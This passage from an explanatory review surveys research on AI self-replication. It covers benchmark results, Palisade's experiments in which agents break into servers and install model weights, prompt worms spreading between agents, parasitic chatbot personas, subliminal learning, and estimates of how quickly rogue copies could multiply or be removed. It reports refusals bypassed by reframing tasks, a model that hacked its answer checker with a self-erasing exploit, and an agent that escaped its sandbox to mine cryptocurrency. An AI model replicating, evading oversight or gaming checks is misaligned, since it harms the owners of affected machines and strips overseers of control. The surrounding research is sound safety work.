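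AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, gives newer figures for 11 of the 20 task families. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models had passed 60% by the summer of 2025. Models were still best at getting money and computers, and weakest at running on those computers and staying there. The Fudan agents had managed this last step, but they already had their start-up programs, whereas AISI's tasks included building lasting installations from scratch.

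AISI judged in that report that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and it had seen no model try to replicate spontaneously. AISI's shorter summary, *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, adds that even a perfect score would not mean that a model could or would try to replicate. The figures cover only models released up to October 2025, and the leading models have become far more capable since.

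Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on five short tasks in *SOCK*, a smaller and less informative benchmark from the same year. The tasks included copying the agent's code into a folder or into a neighbouring container, and the models passed 26 of the 40 attempts. None of the tasks involved copying weights, and the researchers left out the need to pay for computing because it was too complicated to simulate.

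SOCK's overall score is also hard to interpret because it gives so much weight to speed and low resource use. Gemini 2.5 Pro came last despite passing all five tasks, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed two and tied for first.

### Replication that starts with a break-in

By 2026, agents had copied themselves to places where they already had access, and other models had done some of the remaining stages separately. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, combined several of these stages in one test. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that had to break into a server, copy a language model onto it along with the program and instructions that made it an agent, and get the copy running. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered a request.

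Each server ran a website in which the researchers had planted one fairly simple security flaw. The agent had the server's address but had to find and exploit the flaw itself. Air and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments, with many wordings of the instructions.

Four open-weight Qwen models tried to copy their own weights. The results below are for the first server and exclude runs in which the model refused.

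| Model | Working copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 9 of 47 runs | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0 of 25 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 4 of 31 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 48 | 33% |

The smallest model had the highest success rate and needed only one professional graphics processor, while the largest needed two. Comparing the two 35B models suggests quick progress, since only the newer one ever succeeded. Many of the largest model's failures came at the handover from the agent that broke in to the agent that would do the copying, so a better arrangement of the two agents might raise its success rate without any change to the model.

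Air and colleagues then tested whether a copy could make further copies, which distinguishes self-replication from installing software. They saved the state of a server after a successful run and used it as the starting point for an attack on a second server, and later a third. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9% of runs at the second hop and 6% at the third, again excluding refusals. If the three hops were independent and the agent had one try at each, it would complete the chain about once in 930 attempts. Refusals would make this rarer, since the model refused in 327 of 421 runs at the third hop.

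In another demonstration, the researchers used the smaller Qwen3.6-27B and four rented machines, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They gave one instruction to an agent on the first machine. It broke into the second and installed a copy of itself, which did the same to the third. The chain reached the fourth machine in 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, and the researchers then stopped it. This is good evidence that such a chain is possible, but a single completed chain doesn't show how often one would succeed. The researchers had also arranged for each copy to find its next target under the same name.

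### What rose from 6% to 81%

The most widely repeated numbers from the Palisade study are for closed models. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of runs (29 of 36) and GPT-5.4 in 33% (12 of 36). Neither model copied itself, because both run on their companies' computers and the agents had no access to their weights. The researchers gave them the weights of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B to install instead, so in each successful run they helped another model reproduce.

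Air and colleagues explain this clearly, saying they wanted to estimate how well open-weight models would do once they became as capable as the leading closed ones. The figures are reasonable for that purpose but much less useful for judging whether Claude or GPT could escape, because escape would require getting the weights out of Anthropic or OpenAI, which the experiment did not test.

The study also concludes that success rose from 6% for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81% for Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later. Both were tested on the same server with the same Qwen weights to install. The number of runs is small, but the difference is far too large to be chance. The counts for each step show which steps account for the difference.

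| Runs that reached each step | Opus 4 (May 2025) | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed to the task | 36 | 37 | 36 |
| Took full control of the server | 36 | 37 | 35 |
| Copied the weights onto it | 8 | 32 | 35 |
| Started the model | 4 | 26 | 34 |
| Got an answer from it | 2 | 6 | 29 |

Opus 4 already broke into the server every time, so none of the improvement was in hacking. Opus 4.5 was much better at moving the weights across, and Opus 4.6 was much better at getting the installed model to work. GPT-5 shows the same pattern as Opus 4, getting into the server in 45 of 47 runs but never producing a working copy.

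Engineers routinely install language models on servers, and AI companies have good reason to train their models to do it well. The rise from 6% to 81% is therefore a real improvement in a skill that replication needs, and developers are unlikely to hold it back. Because the break-in was so easy, we can infer almost nothing from these numbers about progress against servers that are hard to enter.

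The rates also leave out refusals, which makes sense for measuring ability but overstates how often the agents completed the task. Counting refusals lowers Opus 4.6's rate slightly, to 29 of 40, and GPT-5.4's to 12 of 82, or 15%. Refusals offer limited protection. Air and colleagues found that presenting the task as a hacking competition or a safety test could get around them, and further training can remove them from open-weight models.

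The results also don't quite support the comparison Air and colleagues draw between GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-27B, which both scored 33%. Qwen had a smaller set of weights to move and could divide the work between two agents, while GPT-5.4 did everything in one session.

### Objections from security experts

Outside experts were more impressed by the speed of progress than by the break-ins. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence described the experiment as an agent carrying out a series of fairly standard intrusion tasks. Antoine Casanova-Mazet of HIM Business School called it "more a worm with a planner attached". Worms are harmful programs that copy themselves from one computer to another, and they have done so for decades without AI.

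The servers were also much easier to attack than most real ones. Air and colleagues acknowledge that the servers had no website firewalls, limits on repeated attempts or systems for detecting intruders. They also stored login details where real websites rarely keep them. A target also needs enough storage and a powerful graphics processor to run the copy, which few servers on the public internet have. Air and colleagues think finding such servers would probably be the hardest part, but they did not test it.

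Another objection is that the copying would be easy to notice. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B take up about 119 gigabytes. Sending them takes about 16 minutes at one gigabit per second, a common speed inside an office network, and about 13 hours over a home connection that uploads at 20 megabits per second. Watkins thinks that a model as large as Anthropic's Mythos could not feasibly spread this way.

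Air and colleagues reply that AI companies and research groups routinely move files of this size, so a transfer on their networks would not stand out. They add that each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, while companies typically need 10 days to detect an intrusion. The reply is convincing for networks that already run AI models, which are also the ones with suitable hardware. It is weaker for an ordinary office, where a transfer of 119 gigabytes to a machine that has never run a language model ought to attract attention. The 10-day figure also covers intrusions in general, most of which presumably involve much smaller files.

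Watkins considers criminals a more realistic worry than a model that spreads on its own initiative. The Palisade experiments fit this view, because people chose the goal and the target every time. A criminal could do the same with a model that has no wish to spread.

A study from the following month used a network that was closer to a real one. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, released an agent with an open-weight model into an isolated network of 33 machines with known security flaws, and over 15 week-long runs it copied itself to 62% of them on average, in chains of up to seven generations. The agent made no attempt to hide, and its copies on weaker devices had to rely on a language model running on another captured machine. (In October 2026, Anthropic warned that small models might soon spread among household devices too, as Nolan (2026)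 reported in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*.)

### What the models had to do alone

Models have done more of the work themselves since 2023, especially breaking into computers and getting a copy to run. But the original definition of ARA requires a model to earn money, use it to pay for a computer and then copy itself there, and no model did all of this in any of these tests.

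| Test | What the researchers provided | What the model had to do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Kinniment and colleagues, 2023 | Accounts for most tasks, and people who overrode refusals | Separate tasks related to ARA, never a complete replication |
| Pan and colleagues, 2024 | The model's own weights and start-up programs, on the machine where the copy would run | Work out how to start a second copy |
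| Pan and colleagues, 2025 | The passkey to a new container on the same server | Request the container, move its weights and program there, add missing software and start the copy |
| AISI, 2025 | Simulated banks, cloud companies and networks | Tasks from all four stages, but never the whole sequence |
| Raizada and colleagues, 2025 | A command line and, for one task, a second container | Copy the agent's code or keep a program running, without any weights |
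| Air and colleagues, 2026, with Qwen | The address of a server with a planted flaw and suitable hardware | Break in, copy its own weights and program, start the copy and, in some runs, continue to another server |
| Air and colleagues, 2026, with Claude and GPT | The same kind of server, and Qwen's weights | Break in and install Qwen |
| Guan and colleagues, 2026 | An isolated network with known flaws, and a program that supplied the model with security information | Choose targets, break in, copy itself and continue from the new machines |

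## Spread through prompts, personas and training data: from 2024

To copy itself in the Palisade tests, a model had to move a very large file of weights to a new machine, but changing the behaviour of a running model can take less than a page of text. Since 2024, researchers have studied how traits pass between AI systems without any weights being copied, through messages between agents, characters that users carry between chatbots, and training data.

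### Messages between AI agents

In 2024, Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi demonstrated a worm that spreads through prompts. They named it Morris II, after a worm that spread across the early internet in 1988. Their target was an email assistant that stores incoming messages and looks up relevant ones when it drafts a reply. The malicious message contains instructions to repeat its text in the reply and to add private details from other emails. If the model obeys, the reply carries the text to another person, whose assistant stores it in turn, without anyone opening an attachment or clicking on a link.

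The test used 2,000 messages from 20 employees of the energy company Enron, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). In one configuration, about one generated message in five compromised a new assistant. This controlled test shows that such a worm is feasible, not that one has spread among real email users. *AgentWorm* (2026) adds that attacks of this kind stop once the assistant no longer looks up the infected message. Its own attack on the agent software OpenClaw persisted and passed through several agents in turn.

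In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied what makes such texts spread. Each text promoted a belief or an action and included an instruction to pass it on. The researchers had a language model rewrite the texts over several generations and kept those that spread best.

In one set of tests, an infected agent and a new one could exchange messages for ten turns each. The researchers then erased the conversation, so the text survived only if the new agent had saved it to a file. Most infected agents (88%) saved it in a file that becomes part of their instructions every time they start, and these agents infected the next one in 55% of meetings. Agents that saved it elsewhere infected the next one in only 17% of meetings, mostly because they never mentioned the text.

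If an infected agent meets c new agents and infects each with probability p, the average number of new infections is

R = c · p

The text spreads if R is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1. If each infected agent has three meetings and p is 0.55, R is 1.65, and one infected agent leads to about 150 new infections in the tenth round. If p is 0.17, R is 0.51, and the number of new infections roughly halves each round.

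More capable models were not always less susceptible. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected the text even when it began in the model's own file, and warned the other agent about it. But GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. A short warning about self-spreading ideas in an agent's instructions protected it almost completely. Papadopoulos and colleagues bred more than 150 new texts against Haiku agents with this warning, and none got further than one agent. Some warned agents persuaded infected ones to delete the text.

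Without such a warning, a text can spread to most agents in a group. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) describes groups of 30 agents that could read each other's files and started with three infected files. The infection reached 90–100% of agents running DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 60–80% of those running GPT-5.6 Luna, and a few agents did most of the spreading.

There is much less evidence of this outside the laboratory. Papadopoulos and colleagues searched about 700,000 posts, written up to March 2026, on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. In roughly 2,000 of them, an agent was trying to get others to spread something. The most prominent attempt came mainly from seven accounts that posted in sync, probably under one person's control. Some other agents reposted the message, but they stopped soon after the seven accounts did, which suggests they had not been spreading it to one another.

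### What survives retelling

Agents often reword a message when they pass it on, so its content drifts. In one chain, a text promoting American dominance eventually became a note about the agents' dependence on Linux computers. Texts that drifted like this could still spread as well as before. They kept whatever got them passed on, which was not necessarily what their authors cared about.

Texts that included an instruction to copy them word for word drifted much less. Papadopoulos and colleagues followed four of these texts through 20 rounds of infection, and all four survived. Two accumulated changes, and some of the changed versions infected new agents more often than the originals had. This was natural selection on a small scale, because nobody picked the better versions. One version included a passage encouraging later agents to alter it. But the researchers had bred the original texts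 to spread, so the experiment doesn't show that such texts would arise without help.

### Personas that users carry

Chatbot characters, or personas, spread mostly through people. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez describes personas whose users began to promote them online. She read at least several hundred accounts, mostly on Reddit, and recorded 115 cases. She guessed that the total was between 2,000 and tens of thousands.

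The cases were much alike. A user, usually of OpenAI's GPT-4o, came to believe that the chatbot had woken up, then posted long texts, written largely by the chatbot, about spirals, recursion and AI consciousness. Lopez calls a persona parasitic if it spreads and also harms its user, for example by feeding delusions.

A persona can spread through two kinds of text. A "seed" is a short prompt meant to bring out a persona of this general type. A "spore" is a fuller record of one particular persona, which lets a user continue it in another chat or on another company's model. Lopez tried a few seeds on the newer ChatGPT 5, and about half worked. This is some evidence that text alone can pass on a persona, but she doesn't report how often that model produces one without a seed.

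It is harder to tell whether most of the cases spread this way. Lopez found almost none from before January 2025 and a sudden rise at the start of April, which she attributes mainly to an update to GPT-4o on March 27. If the update caused the rise, the cases could have appeared without spreading from user to user. Lopez thinks the main themes arose independently in most cases, since users were upset to find "their" insights in other people's posts.

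The experiments with agents also point to a common source. When Papadopoulos and colleagues asked a model to write new self-spreading texts, 96% had themes of consciousness or persistence, compared with 99% of the texts that had undergone selection. Most other models they tried also tended to produce such mystical or science-fiction themes. Similar personas can therefore appear in different places without one descending from another.

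One reader objected that Lopez had left out why users took part, and suggested that many may have thought they were helping a fellow being in need. Lopez replied that the chatbots also inflated users' sense of importance, and that a persona can be parasitic even if its user consents. That may be right, but users' motives still matter for explaining the spread, because someone who already longed for such a companion might have promoted any chatbot that played along.

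*Persona Parasitology*, a later essay, argues that an underlying pattern of information is what gets copied, and that the persona is more like a symptom. A kind and sincere persona could therefore belong to a pattern that harms its users as it spreads. The essay predicts that patterns that depend on a long relationship with one user will become less harmful, since they need that user to stay well enough to continue. A pattern that only needs someone to upload a manifesto can do more harm and still spread.

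*Persona Parasitology* also predicted that distinct strains would appear within about a year, and proposed that if cases still looked alike in late 2026, this should count as evidence against strong selection. Readers' rough impressions suggested that the number of cases was falling. One commenter who rechecked the originally tracked cases reported that only about half were still active in December. Others linked the decline to GPT-4o's retirement. If they are right, the personas depended heavily on one model, and sharing seeds was not enough to sustain their numbers.

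Users' attachment did help the model itself. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o in August 2025, a campaign by its users brought it back within days.

### Traits hidden in training data

Some users also hoped that their posts would end up in the training data of later models. A trait can pass through data that never mention it. Cloud and colleagues named this effect subliminal learning in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes their experiment. They told one model, the teacher, to be obsessed with something such as cats and had it continue lists of numbers. They then trained another model, the student, on those numbers. The student sometimes picked up the obsession. This worked reliably with GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also with a small Qwen model.

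Cloud and colleagues found little transfer between models with different starting weights, and they gave a mathematical reason, which can be put in simplified form. Let d be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its preference, and let J be the table of how much each output shifts when each weight changes. If teacher and student started out identical, their outputs now differ by about Jd. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJd, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. Comparing this direction with the teacher's gives

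d · (JᵀJd) = |Jd|² ≥ 0

When the result is positive, the student moves partly in the direction the teacher moved, whatever the training data are about. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so the guarantee does not hold. Even with the same starting weights, the guarantee applies only to the weights as a whole, so a particular preference may not transfer.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) measured how much the shared start matters. They used Pythia models with 160 million weights and compared each student with control students trained on numbers from a model without the preference. The gain is the increase in the probability of naming the teacher's favourite animal.

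| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, training data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |

Models therefore don't need to share a starting point for the effect to occur, but it is usually small when they don't. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between two other model families. After training on numbers from an OLMo model that favored tigers, a Qwen model chose tigers 2.6% of the time, down from 8.4%.

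Part of the hidden signal is how often the biased teacher uses each number. Tang and colleagues made new lists of random numbers that matched the teacher's only in these frequencies. Pythia students trained on the new lists still showed 40–92% of the original effect, but OLMo models showed only 5–36%.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to a common shortcut, training only a small set of added weights. Tang and colleagues also produced it by training all of a model's weights, so the shortcut cannot be the whole explanation. But most of the experiments involve small models and harmless preferences. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) also found that the strength of the effect varied considerably across the 30 traits it compared.

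The effect can also last more than one generation. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) describes chains in which each model learned from the output of the one before. If the trait reached the first student, it faded slowly but was still present in later ones.

### Reproduction or contagion

People pass on ideas and habits by teaching as well as by raising children. The Shakers, a celibate Christian sect, grew to several thousand members in the nineteenth-century United States by converting adults and taking in orphans.

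A text that agents copy from file to file multiplies in a similar way. Each copy resembles the one before and can lead to more, so the text reproduces. It is a scaffolded reproducer, like a virus, because it relies on agents to copy it. More agents become infected as the text spreads, but the number of agents stays the same.

The three routes meet the conditions for natural selection to different degrees.

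| What spreads | Variation | Inheritance | Effect on the number of copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text passed between agents | Agents reword it | Close if agents copy it word for word, otherwise loose | Some variants infected more agents in experiments |
| Personas carried by users | Users and chatbots write new seeds and spores | Some seeds bring out a similar persona | Likely, but nobody has separated it from users' enthusiasm |
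| Traits passed on in training data | Teachers have different traits | Strong between models with the same start, usually weak otherwise | No sign that such a preference wins a model more students |

Seeds and spores reproduce when users copy them, much as chain letters do. A persona that appears because thousands of people are using the same model has not reproduced, and its users have not passed it to each other.

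Subliminal learning is contagion when the student already exists, as it did in these experiments, because the student stays mostly the same and picks up a trait. Human teaching has no close equivalent. It would be like passing on a love of owls by dictating random numbers, but only reliably to an identical twin. When a developer instead builds a new model by training it on another's output, as Hintze did with his child model, the result is closer to reproduction, because the new model is a new individual that resembles its teacher and could teach others.

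None of these routes requires a model to want copies of itself. An infected agent may work hard to spread a text, but it is not copying its own weights, and it can stop once someone deletes the text from its files. Developers decide which models become teachers, and a model's preference for tigers would hardly affect that choice, though a habit of flattering users might.

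## How fast AI copies could multiply and whether they could be stopped: estimates since 2024

An agent that picks up a self-spreading text already runs on a computer that somebody set up and pays for, but a model that has copied itself without permission has to find and keep its own computers. To become a lasting population, the copies need hardware with enough memory to run them, and either an income to pay for it or a way to use other people's machines. They also have to start new copies faster than people remove the old ones. In the AI Security Institute's tests, models struggled to keep access to computers.

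### METR's estimate of 2024

In November 2024, METR published an analysis of "rogue replication", in which AI agents that nobody controls acquire resources and multiply. METR went through the steps of this process in order, looking for one that would reliably stop it.

The process starts when a capable model gets beyond its developer's control, whether because the developer publishes the weights, a thief takes them, or the model copies itself out. Agents running the model then need money. METR's main example of how they could get it was business email fraud, in which a criminal poses as a colleague or supplier and asks for a payment. METR estimated that agents able to compete with human fraudsters could take in hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

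The agents would spend the money on chips and run more copies. METR thought the population could reach thousands or even millions of "human equivalents", each being enough AI labour to do one person's work. The copies would also have to survive, and METR expected the authorities to struggle to find them if they were spread over many small, hidden sites. It found no decisive barrier at any step.

As a rough calculation, suppose the agents have $200 million a year to spend and can rent an H100, a chip widely used in data centres, for $2 an hour, or $17,520 a year. They could then keep about 11,400 chips running. That would equal 11,400 people if each chip does the work of one person, or 114,000 if each does the work of ten. A population equivalent to millions of people would need a much larger income or much more efficient models.

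The income is also uncertain. Human criminals can use the same models to commit the same frauds, which would leave less money for agents working for themselves. Even if the police cannot stop the frauds, companies that rent out chips can check who their customers are, and a larger population of AI copies is easier to notice. METR concluded that no single step is a decisive barrier, but the whole sequence could still be unlikely.

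Some steps look easier now than in 2024, especially installing a model on a captured server, which accounted for the rise from 6% to 81% in Palisade's tests. Live Science also mentions a December 2025 study in which scientists linked with Alibaba said that an experimental agent had broken out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. Mining is a way to make money from computing power, but it is still several steps away from renting a server and starting a copy on it.

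A rogue copy might not need an income if it ran on its developer's machines. In 2026 METR examined the possibility of small rogue deployments inside four AI companies. A company can search its records for such copies, but models sometimes hide what they have done. The podcast host Robert Wiblin describes a model at Anthropic that gave up on a hard cryptographic puzzle and tricked the program checking its answer, using an exploit it had designed to erase itself afterwards.

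### Fifteen television boxes

METR's agents mostly had to pay for powerful chips. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), by two researchers at Anthropic, examines whether a population of AI copies could instead run on cheap household devices belonging to other people. It concludes that small models may be months away from being able to copy themselves across such devices.

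They first showed that the hardware can run a fairly large model. They bought 15 unbranded Android television boxes for about $55 each and connected them. The model was a version of Google's Gemma 4 with 26 billion weights, far too large for the 4 gigabytes of memory in each box, so each box held only a part of it. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second, so a paragraph of 100 words takes between five and six minutes.

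A second experiment tested whether a small model could get another model running on unfamiliar hardware. *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, identifies the models as Qwen3.5-9B, which has 9 billion weights, and Llama 3.1 8B, which is similar in size. Qwen had to install Llama on nine types of hardware, including a small hobbyist board, a Mac and a gaming graphics card, and succeeded on eight. It read the error messages and tried something else, whereas an ordinary worm carries fixed instructions and fails on a device its author did not plan for.

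The model did better when it could learn from earlier failures. In a test over six generations, each new instance received the notes of the previous ones. The success rate rose from 45% in the first generation to between 61% and 84% in later ones. The weights stayed the same, so only the notes improved. Zhou and Freeman also let the small model consult a much stronger one, Claude Opus 4.8. According to 量子位, this did not help because the small model could not produce useful questions when it got stuck.

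The third experiment was the only one in which anything spread. Zhou and Freeman set up eight cloud computers to behave like Android devices and put an AI worm on one of them. It had to find the other machines, copy itself to them and get a working model running on each. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five runs and seven in the fifth. Smaller models could do individual steps but, Nolan reports, could not combine them.

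### What the tests left out

The eight machines accepted connections without a password, so the worm did not have to break into any of them. Saxton (2026) notes in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* that Zhou and Freeman treat the results as an upper bound for this reason and write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

GLM-5.2 also installed Llama 3.1 8B rather than a copy of itself, much as Claude installed Qwen's weights in Palisade's tests. A television box would need a smaller model than GLM-5.2, but there is no evidence that Llama could have continued the chain without GLM-5.2, and the failures of other small models suggest that it could not.

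The other two experiments simplified the task in different ways. The researchers, not an agent, divided Gemma among the television boxes, which were all on one local network. In the hardware test, Qwen had to install a model but did not have to find the device or gain access to it.

| Experiment | Result | What it did not test |
|---|---|---|
| Television boxes | 26-billion-weight model ran at 0.39 tokens a second | Spreading, or an agent setting up the boxes |
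| Nine types of hardware | Qwen3.5-9B got a model running on eight | Finding devices and gaining access to them |
| Eight simulated devices | GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five runs | Getting past a login, or copying GLM-5.2 itself |

A real replicator on household devices would have to do all of this together, and run its model on the devices it had captured. If taking over and setting up another 15 boxes required 100,000 tokens (an invented figure), one group would need about three days just to generate them at 0.39 tokens a second. Reuters' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) likewise reports that a worm on weak hardware could take days to complete parts of the process.

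Zhou and Freeman forecast that models with 30 billion weights or fewer will match GLM-5.2 on the simplified test by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. They say only that small replicators "may be possible soon after". The test does not require a model to break into devices, so treating the forecast as a date for a working replicator also assumes that the missing steps are not much harder than the tested ones. Breaking into poorly secured devices may be easy, since ordinary malware does it all the time. Running the whole process at a token every few seconds, on machines that people unplug, could be a bigger obstacle.

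Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, rejected the study's headline outright. He objected that the researchers' own software started the agents, that the agents had orders to spread and that the target machines required no login. The last point seriously limits what the test shows. The orders matter less, because Zhou and Freeman were testing whether the agents could spread, not whether they would tend to do so on their own.

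### From 15 devices to two million

Botnets, networks of hijacked devices controlled by one operator, show how many machines might be available. One called Kimwolf infected over two million devices at its peak, mostly cheap television boxes and routers. A group of 15 of these devices could run one copy of the 26-billion-weight model, so two million could run about 133,000 copies.

量子位 reports that these copies would together produce 80,000 tokens a second, about as much as 40 H100 chips. But at the measured speed of 0.39 tokens a second per group, 133,000 groups would produce only about 52,000, equivalent to about 26 chips by the same conversion. Reaching 80,000 would require about 0.6 tokens a second from each group.

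Even this may be too high. A model split across 15 boxes has to pass intermediate results between them for every token. The boxes in the experiment were on the same local network, while most of Kimwolf's devices would have been in separate homes, so messages between them would take longer.

Zhou and Freeman expect a population of this kind to double in a matter of days. If N₀ is the number of devices at the start and T is the doubling time in days, then after t days, as long as nobody removes any, the number is

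N(t) = N₀ · 2^(t/T)

If, for illustration, the population doubled every three days, one group of 15 devices would need 17 doublings, or 51 days, to reach almost two million (15 × 131,072 = 1,966,080). It would have only about 1,000 devices after 18 days and would gain half its final size in the last three days.

Now suppose that people clean a share m of the infected devices each day and prevent them from being infected again. The population then changes each day by a factor of

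2^(1/T) · (1 − m)

The number of AI copies shrinks if the share of devices they lose each day, m, is greater than 1 − 2^(−1/T), where T is the doubling time in days. With a doubling time of three days, the threshold is about 21% of devices a day.

| Doubling time | Time from 15 devices to two million | Daily removal needed to stop growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 17 days | 50% |
| 3 days | 51 days | 21% |
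| 7 days | 119 days | 9% |
| 14 days | 238 days | 5% |

Removing fewer devices still gives defenders more time. If they remove 10% a day, the population with a three-day doubling time takes about 94 days to reach two million instead of 51. Removing 25% a day shrinks the population, but only by half every 12 days, so defenders who started at two million would need over eight months to remove nearly all of it.

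The percentages are the same at every population size, but the number of devices to clean grows with the population. Holding a population of 1,000 steady means cleaning about 206 devices a day, while holding two million steady means cleaning about 413,000. Early detection therefore matters more than almost anything else. The companies in Palisade's comparison typically needed ten days to detect an intrusion, and in ten days this population would grow tenfold.

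The AI copies could not keep doubling indefinitely, because they would enter the easiest devices first and spread more slowly as those ran out. Rival botnets also compete for the same machines.

### Finding and removing the copies

Shutting down a model in a data centre is comparatively simple, because its developer or the data centre's owner can switch it off. Zhou and Freeman emphasize that a population of copies on household devices has no central point of control. Thousands of owners would have to act, or the manufacturers and internet providers that serve them.

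Epidemiologists describe the task with the same number R that applies to self-spreading texts, the average number of new infections that each infection causes. If a device infects b others a day and stays infected for L days on average, then

R = b · L

A three-day doubling time corresponds to b of about 0.23. R then falls below 1 if the average device stays infected for less than about 4.3 days, which is equivalent to the 21% threshold. Defenders can lower L by finding infected devices sooner, or lower b by making devices harder to enter. For example, Britain has banned weak default passwords on connected devices, which also protects them against ordinary worms.

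An AI worm is also larger than an ordinary one. Even a compressed model with several billion weights takes up several gigabytes, and an internet provider could notice a television box uploading files of that size, since few do. Downloading them would be less suspicious because streaming a film also uses gigabytes. Monitoring uploads is most useful while the worm is spreading, because established copies need to exchange much less data.

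Dividing a model among many boxes creates another weakness. 量子位 writes that unplugging any one box would hardly affect the network. That is true of two million devices as a whole, but a group of 15 can stop working when it loses a single box, because the missing box held part of the model. If people remove 10% of the boxes each day at random, the chance that a given group keeps all of its boxes for a day is

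0.9^15 ≈ 0.21

So about four groups in five would be interrupted every day, even with 90% of the boxes still infected. Groups could keep spare boxes or find replacements, but both would take memory or time, and the groups would have little of either. A population that depends on groups might therefore stop growing well before defenders reached the 21% threshold.

Smaller models avoid this problem by running on a single device, but they are much less capable. Saxton put a model with one billion weights on the small computer that controls part of his house. It wrote about 13 tokens a second, over 30 times as fast as the 15 television boxes together, and passed six of his eight checks. But when he told it to control only three listed devices, it issued a command to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. A version with four billion weights needed 3.6 gigabytes of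 memory, but the computer had only 3 gigabytes free.

### Many weak copies or a few strong ones

The number of copies is a poor guide to the harm they could do. By the calculation above, two million hijacked boxes provide as much computing as about 26 data-centre chips, which would rent for less than half a million dollars a year at $2 an hour each. The fraudsters in METR's scenario, with $200 million to spend, could run more than 400 times as many chips and put much better models on them.

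A strong model could not easily move onto television boxes. Nolan reports that some leading models may have more than five trillion weights, nearly 200 times as many as the Gemma model. If memory needs rose in proportion, one copy would take up nearly 3,000 boxes, and every token would have to pass through all of them. Such a model needs a data centre, where its owner can watch it and switch it off. But if it escaped to powerful hardware, a few copies might do more damage than many small models, for instance by finding new flaws in widely used software.

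Hijacked devices can do harm without much intelligence. Criminals already use botnets to send spam and flood companies' websites with traffic, which depends on the devices' internet connections. An AI botnet would send no more traffic than an ordinary one of the same size, but it might be harder to get rid of, because it could adapt to new devices and respond to removal attempts, and it would have no operator for the police to arrest. It could also improve without adding devices, by switching to a better small model whenever someone published one.

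In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet" and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, collected reactions from security specialists. Numa Dhamani of iVerify said this would be nearly impossible and very expensive, because the internet consists of many separate networks that run on different technologies. Greg Notch of Expel called the idea of a malicious swarm "far-fetched" and complained that its supporters don't explain how it would happen.

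Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security specialists, called an AI swarm's dependence on models and computing power "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". An ordinary botnet costs its operator little to run once it has captured its devices. If an AI swarm uses a commercial model, the company can cut it off, and if it uses an open-weight model, someone has to pay for the chips.

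Zhou and Freeman's study, published a month later, describes how a model could avoid this constraint by running on devices it has captured, which requires neither a company's permission nor a budget. But the model would have to be one that those devices can run. Lee's argument still holds for a swarm that is both large and highly capable, which Amodei's prediction seems to require.

Some specialists think a swarm could do great damage without taking over the internet. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that breaking into a handful of software suppliers with many customers would be enough to cause trouble worldwide. This danger is more plausible, but it depends on how well the agents can break into well-defended companies and hardly at all on how many copies they can make. People could direct such an attack themselves, and Anthropic has seen criminals switch to open-weight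 models when Claude's safeguards hindered them.

The two dangers would combine if a slow population of copies on household devices captured data-centre chips and used them to run stronger models. Zhou and Freeman consider these chips a clear target for such malware, but Reuters notes that their experiments did not show a model replicating through commercial data centres. Data-centre owners also have the most reason to notice unauthorised use of their hardware, because they cannot sell the time it takes up.

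## Rules on self-replicating AI: from 2017

Removing AI copies that had already spread would be slow and uncertain, so researchers have long asked for rules that apply earlier. Among the first were the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), which grew out of a conference in California. One of the 23 principles calls for "strict safety and control measures", but not a ban, on systems designed to improve or replicate themselves in ways that could rapidly increase their "quality or quantity". Because it covers only systems designed to do this, it would not apply to Omohundro's chess robot, which was not designed to copy itself but does so to play more chess.

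### From strict controls to a red line

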